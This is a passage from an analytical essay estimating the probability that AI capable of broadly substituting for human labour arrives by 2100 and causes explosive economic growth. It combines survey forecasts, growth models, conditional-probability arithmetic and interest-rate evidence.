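They reach their estimate after reviewing nine objections, judging five "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth and four "very unlikely". If "unlikely" means 10% and "very unlikely" means 3%, and the objections are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is about 52%. They argue that the objections aren't independent, because several depend on σ and on how much a large number of clever AI workers can achieve. With the same individual probabilities, this dependence makes it more likely that every objection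 fails, but a mistake about σ would strengthen several of them at once.

Clancy's deepest doubt is about the models themselves, because economists built them to explain growth of a few per cent a year, and simplifications that are harmless at that rate may matter a great deal at 30%. Besiroglu points to periods of growth above 10% a year in China, South Korea and elsewhere, but those countries were adopting technology that already existed. Clancy's doubt applies to the weak-link models too, so it is a reason to avoid probabilities as extreme as 5% or 95%.

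### What economists forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked a wider group of people. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth overall and in three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

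- **Slow.** AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. The table shows median forecasts of annual US growth for 2045 to 2049. The last column gives the range from the median 10th-percentile to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

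| Group | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group forecasts growth close to 30%. Many economists expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mention ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Respondents who forecast the highest growth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles.

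Karger and colleagues also found that the economists disagree more about how much growth each AI scenario would bring than about how capable AI will become. Different growth forecasts for the same scenario account for 19% of the variation in the forecasts for 2045 to 2049, while disagreement about which scenarios are likely accounts for only 0.3%. Most of the rest is individual economists' own uncertainty.

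This suggests that economists would still disagree about growth even if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. But two economists may imagine quite different robots when they read the same scenario, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be about capabilities. The respondents were also a small, self-selected group. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited.

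The rapid scenario resembles broad substitution in what AI can do, and it also requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. But it must happen by 2030, so the 14% is not the probability that such AI arrives by 2100. Respondents also chose whichever scenario fitted best, and a world could fit "rapid" better than "moderate" while AI still fell short on many jobs. The growth forecasts cover only the United States and stop in 2049, so growth could still accelerate in the second half of the century. The median of 3.5% isn't a probability of explosive growth, but the 90th percentile of 7% implies that most economists thought such growth very unlikely by 2049.

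The economists may not have taken the scenario literally. They expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even with AI that had surpassed people at most tasks 20 years earlier. If they expect laws and habits to keep people in those jobs, they are forecasting slow adoption, which is a good reason to expect less growth if such AI is built. If they found the scenario hard to believe, their forecasts are much weaker evidence. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's charts of past growth may also have pulled forecasts towards historical rates.

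Someone who finds Erdil and Besiroglu's models persuasive might start with a 50% probability of such growth if the AI is built. The survey, the long record of steady growth and the possibility that AI arrives too late in the century are reasons to go lower. A probability between 25% and 50% seems defensible. The upper end suits someone who expects AI to do nearly every task and firms to adopt it within a decade or two. The lower end suits someone who expects people to keep a quarter of the work for several decades.

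## Combining the arrival probability with growth beliefs

Explosive growth could happen this century with or without AI capable of broad substitution, so its total probability has two parts. Let A be the arrival of such AI by 2100 and G explosive growth by the same date. Then

P(G) = P(A) × P(G | A) + P(not A) × P(G | not A)

Multiplying an arrival probability of 60% by a conditional growth belief of 25% to 50% gives a joint probability of 15% to 30%.

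The second product is probably tiny. AI that fell short of broad substitution would leave at least half of today's tasks to people. With σ at 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that performing the other half in unlimited amounts would raise output fourfold, which is only 15% growth a year even if it happens within a decade. A rapid recovery from a disaster wouldn't count as explosive growth, because Erdil and Besiroglu require output to exceed its previous record by 30%. If explosive growth without broadly substituting AI has a 1% chance, the second product adds 0.4 percentage points.

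### The published combinations

The table gives the joint probability for different pairs of beliefs. It leaves out the second product, which would add less than one percentage point to any entry.

| Arrival probability | Growth belief 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 6% | 12% | 21% | 30% | 39% |
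| 80% | 8% | 16% | 28% | 40% | 52% |

Multiplying Besiroglu's 80% probability of arrival by his 65% for growth gives 52%. At the end of the debate, he called 25% to 75% a reasonable range for growth, which gives 20% to 60%. Clancy's 10% to 20% for growth gives 8% to 16% with the same 80% for arrival, but Clancy didn't endorse that arrival figure.

Davidson gives a probability of more than 30% that such AI arrives this century, and a probability of more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does. Multiplying them gives at least a 10% chance of explosive growth. Both inputs are lower bounds, so the 10% is also a lower bound and not a best guess.

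People who disagree about the joint probability mostly disagree about growth. Raising the arrival probability from 45% to 75%, the ends of its realistic range, multiplies the joint probability by 1.7, while raising the growth belief from Clancy's 10% to Besiroglu's 65% multiplies it by 6.5.

### AI that arrives too late

Suppose growth is 3% a year when the AI arrives, and the growth rate then doubles every five years. It takes nearly 17 years to reach 30%, so AI built in 2095 would come too late to cause explosive growth this century, as would any built after about 2083. To allow for this, we can treat each arrival year separately and add up the results:

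P(A and G) = sum over years y of P(A in year y) × P(G by 2100 | A in year y)

We can take arrival dates from the four equal groups of arrivals in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP forecast. With a 60% arrival probability, each group has a 15% chance. Suppose also that, with no deadline, growth would eventually become explosive in half of all cases. In half of those, growth becomes explosive within 15 years of arrival, in half of the remainder within the next 15 years, and so on.

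| Middle year of group | Chance of arrival | Share of eventual growth explosions that start by 2100 | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15% | 95% | 7.2% |
| 2045 | 15% | 92% | 6.9% |
| 2057 | 15% | 86% | 6.5% |
| 2082 | 15% | 56% | 4.2% |
| **All** | **60%** | **83%** | **25%** |

Simple multiplication gives 30%, so the deadline removes about a sixth of the total, mostly from the last group. The total depends on the assumed 15 years. It would be 29% with five years and 19% with 30.

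The correction for late arrivals can be made in either factor, but only once. Davidson makes it in his arrival probability by counting only AI that arrives early enough. Erdil and Besiroglu make it in the growth belief, which they define as the chance of explosive growth this century given AGI this century. Multiplying Davidson's 30% by their conditional probability would therefore deduct late arrivals twice. The 25% to 50% range used here already allows for late arrivals, so the 15% to 30% range needs no further reduction.

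Besiroglu's 65% for explosive growth has no deadline, so his 52% is the chance that the AI arrives by 2100 and explosive growth follows, possibly after 2100. With LEAP's dates, the chance that both happen by 2100 is 43% if the median delay before explosive growth is 15 years, and 51% if it is five. The higher figure fits his views better because he expects automation to speed up until it is complete.

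### Two factors about different AIs

The multiplication is valid only if both factors are about the same kind of AI. LEAP's 80% is for AI that does non-physical work. Multiplying it by a 50% growth belief about AI that can also build houses and repair power lines gives 40%, which looks reasonable but combines estimates about two different kinds of AI.

One way to repair the calculation is to split the 80% using the earlier 85% chance that robots follow in time. This gives 68% for AI that can do both kinds of work and 12% for AI that can do only desk work. If the desk-only AI has a 20% chance of causing explosive growth, the total is 0.68 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.20, or about 36%. The error is small here because robots are likely to follow in time, but it would be much larger for someone who expects them to take a century.

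A less obvious mismatch is between AI that exists and AI that firms use. Erdil and Besiroglu condition their growth estimate on "near-complete AI automation" in one place and on AGI in another. Near-complete automation requires that companies have adopted the AI and that the law allows it. If AI capable of broad substitution has a 70% chance of leading to near-complete automation by 2100, then a 60% arrival probability and a 50% growth belief give 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 21%. Leaving out the 70% gives 30%.

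The growth outcomes have to match too. A boom that ended after three years could meet Erdil and Besiroglu's one-year test but fail the ten-year test Besiroglu used in the debate with Clancy.

### Joint probabilities labelled as conditional

In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu put the joint probability of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" this century at about 50%. In their discussion, they call explosive growth "about as likely as not" conditional on near-complete automation. If both probabilities are exactly 50%, the probability of the automation itself is 0.50/0.50, or 100%.

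They probably don't believe that the AI is certain to arrive. A scale in their appendix defines "about as likely as not" as anything from 33% to 66%. If the conditional probability is 66%, a joint probability of 50% implies about a 76% chance of automation. Besiroglu's numbers from the debate fit both statements, since his conditional probability of 65% is within the range and his joint probability of 52% is about even. But the two statements leave much doubt about automation only if the conditional probability is near the top of the range. Someone who reads both phrases as 50% has to be certain that the AI is coming, and the paper offers no argument for its arrival, only a footnote referring to work such as Cotra's.

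Karger and colleagues cite the paper as giving roughly 50% odds of explosive growth if the AI is developed. The 50% in the introduction already includes doubt about whether the AI will be developed, so multiplying it by Besiroglu's 80% probability of arrival, which gives 40%, counts that doubt twice.

The same paper reports that Davidson gives explosive growth a 30% probability conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. In Davidson's own summary, 30% is the probability that such AI arrives. The discrepancy may be a mistake, but it matters little here because his probabilities for arrival and growth are so close. It would matter a great deal for someone whose two probabilities were 80% and 15%.

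### One cause behind both factors

Multiplying the two factors is exact when the second is conditional on the first. But people often estimate them separately, which gives the wrong answer if something they are unsure about affects both.

The most likely candidate is how much intelligence can achieve. If it can achieve a lot, AI researchers' own AI helps them finish sooner, and the finished AI finds ways around shortages and delays. Clancy ends the debate by saying he suspects that intelligence is "too weak a light to see very far", which is why he distrusts both long-range economic models and large claims about AI.

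Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that intelligence is powerful or weak:

| | Chance of arrival | Growth belief | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is powerful | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Intelligence is weak | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 40% | 28% |

The joint probability is 28%, not the 24% she would get by multiplying the averages, 0.60 × 0.40. The AI is twice as likely to be built if intelligence is powerful, so learning that it had been built would raise her probability that intelligence is powerful from one half to two thirds. She should therefore use the growth probability she would hold after learning this, which is 47%, and 0.60 × 0.47 is 28%.

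This is also a reason to be cautious about combining one factor from an optimist with the other from a sceptic. Clancy's 10% to 20% might be higher if he shared Besiroglu's reasons for putting the probability of arrival at 80%.

Some links work in the opposite direction. If AI arrives later, chips will probably be cheaper, so the economy could add AI workers faster after it arrives. Governments might also be most determined to ban AI if they expect it to transform the economy within a few years, and a ban would prevent arrival in the cases where growth would have been fastest. These effects probably don't fully cancel the first, but a correction of more than a few percentage points would be hard to defend.

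### From a growth forecast back to arrival

The rule also works in reverse. P(G) can't be smaller than the joint probability, so

P(A) ≤ P(G) / P(G | A)

Someone who gives explosive growth a 5% chance this century, and a 50% chance if AI that can broadly substitute for human workers is built, can't consistently give that AI more than a 10% chance of being built. If she thinks its arrival is 60% likely, she has to lower the 50% to about 8% or less, or raise the 5% to at least 30%. Either change would make her estimates consistent, so she needs other grounds for choosing between them.

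In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster gave a 74.8% chance of AGI by 2100 but only a 2.75% chance that the world economy would ever grow by more than 15% in a year, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. These figures imply at most a 4% chance of such growth if AGI arrives. The experts' medians, 85% and 19%, imply at most 22%. Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, and only about a dozen experts answered. Still, the superforecasters' figure is far below even Clancy's.

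The tournament's definition of AGI, which relied on Nick Bostrom's verdict, probably explains part of this. A follow-up survey instead asked about cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070 and AI-driven growth above 15% a 3.8% chance by then, so their growth belief could be at most 29%. Experts gave 25% and 16%, so theirs could be at most 64%.

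The follow-up survey's forecasts also contradict each other. The survey defined transformative AI simply as a year in which world output grew by more than 15%. When a question asked about such growth by 2100 without mentioning AI, superforecasters gave it a 3% chance and experts 10%. Both figures are lower than the same groups' forecasts of transformative AI by 2070, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that they thought about AI only when the question named it.

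This weakens the common argument that AI able to transform the economy must be unlikely because economists expect steady growth until 2100. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) tests the argument against the most thorough survey of long-run growth forecasts he could find. The experts' average forecast was that output per head would grow by 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth up to 2100 would be below 5%. Read strictly, their answers are consistent with a chance of explosive growth as high as 9%, but the curves that best fit their answers put it far below 1%. With a growth belief of 50%, the arrival probability could be at most 18% under the strict reading and under 2% using the fitted curves.

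Davidson replies that the experts saw growth data for only the twentieth century and no information about advanced AI. Nobody asked them about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Growth could also explode late in the period and the average would still be low. If output per head grows by 2% a year for 64 years and then by 20% a year for ten, the average is about 4.3%, still below 5%.

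Davidson found that most papers projecting the world economy to 2100 assume that technology improves at a constant rate, and all of them take the number of workers from outside the model, often from United Nations population projections. The models therefore leave out the possibility of building AI that can broadly substitute for human workers. Their forecasts are much closer to P(G | not A) than to P(G), and they can't be evidence that such AI won't arrive because they already assume it doesn't.

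Karger and colleagues asked economists to consider AI, and most expected only modest growth even if AI progress was rapid. A critic can use this forecast as an argument against arrival only by combining it with a growth belief like Besiroglu's, which these economists don't hold.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer another forecast from which to infer the probability of transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer in 30 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either expectation should therefore raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out on the Effective Altruism Forum that real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating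 it. Their academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), derives both effects from standard theory.

How far rates should rise depends on the probability. In the standard theory, a bond is worth more if it pays out when people need the money. Suppose, to make the effect as large as possible, that an extra dollar would be worthless after explosive growth. A probability p of such growth before the bond pays out, T years from now, then lowers the bond's price by a fraction p. This raises its yearly interest rate by

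−ln(1 − p)/T

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate on a 30-year bond, a 20% chance at most 0.7 points and a 50% chance at most 2.3 points. The assumptions in the timing table imply about an 8% chance of explosive growth by 2056, which would add less than 0.3 points. Ageing populations and government borrowing also move long-term rates, and nobody could distinguish so small an effect from theirs. Low rates are therefore evidence against an 80% chance of explosive growth within 30 years, but compatible with a 60% chance that broad substitution arrives by 2100.

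The argument from low interest rates is even weaker for arrival than for growth. Leaving aside the risk of extinction, someone certain that the AI would exist by 2056 who shared Clancy's 10% growth belief would also expect rates to rise by at most 0.35 points. The bonds also mature before the end of the century. Even if low rates ruled out arrival before 2065, a 60% forecast with LEAP's dates would still leave a 27% chance of arrival by 2100 (0.15/0.55).

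Others dispute that interest rates should rise at all. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, someone who expects today's goods to get cheaper may save less, but someone who expects treatments for ageing to go on sale in 2050 may save more to afford them.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that disagree about how transformative AI would affect interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth because it will be strategically valuable once transformative AI exists, and this could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In a newer paper of his, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand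 for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, so they are willing to pay heavily for safe assets. If it is unclear in theory whether the AI would raise or lower interest rates, low rates justify changing the arrival probability by one or two percentage points at most.
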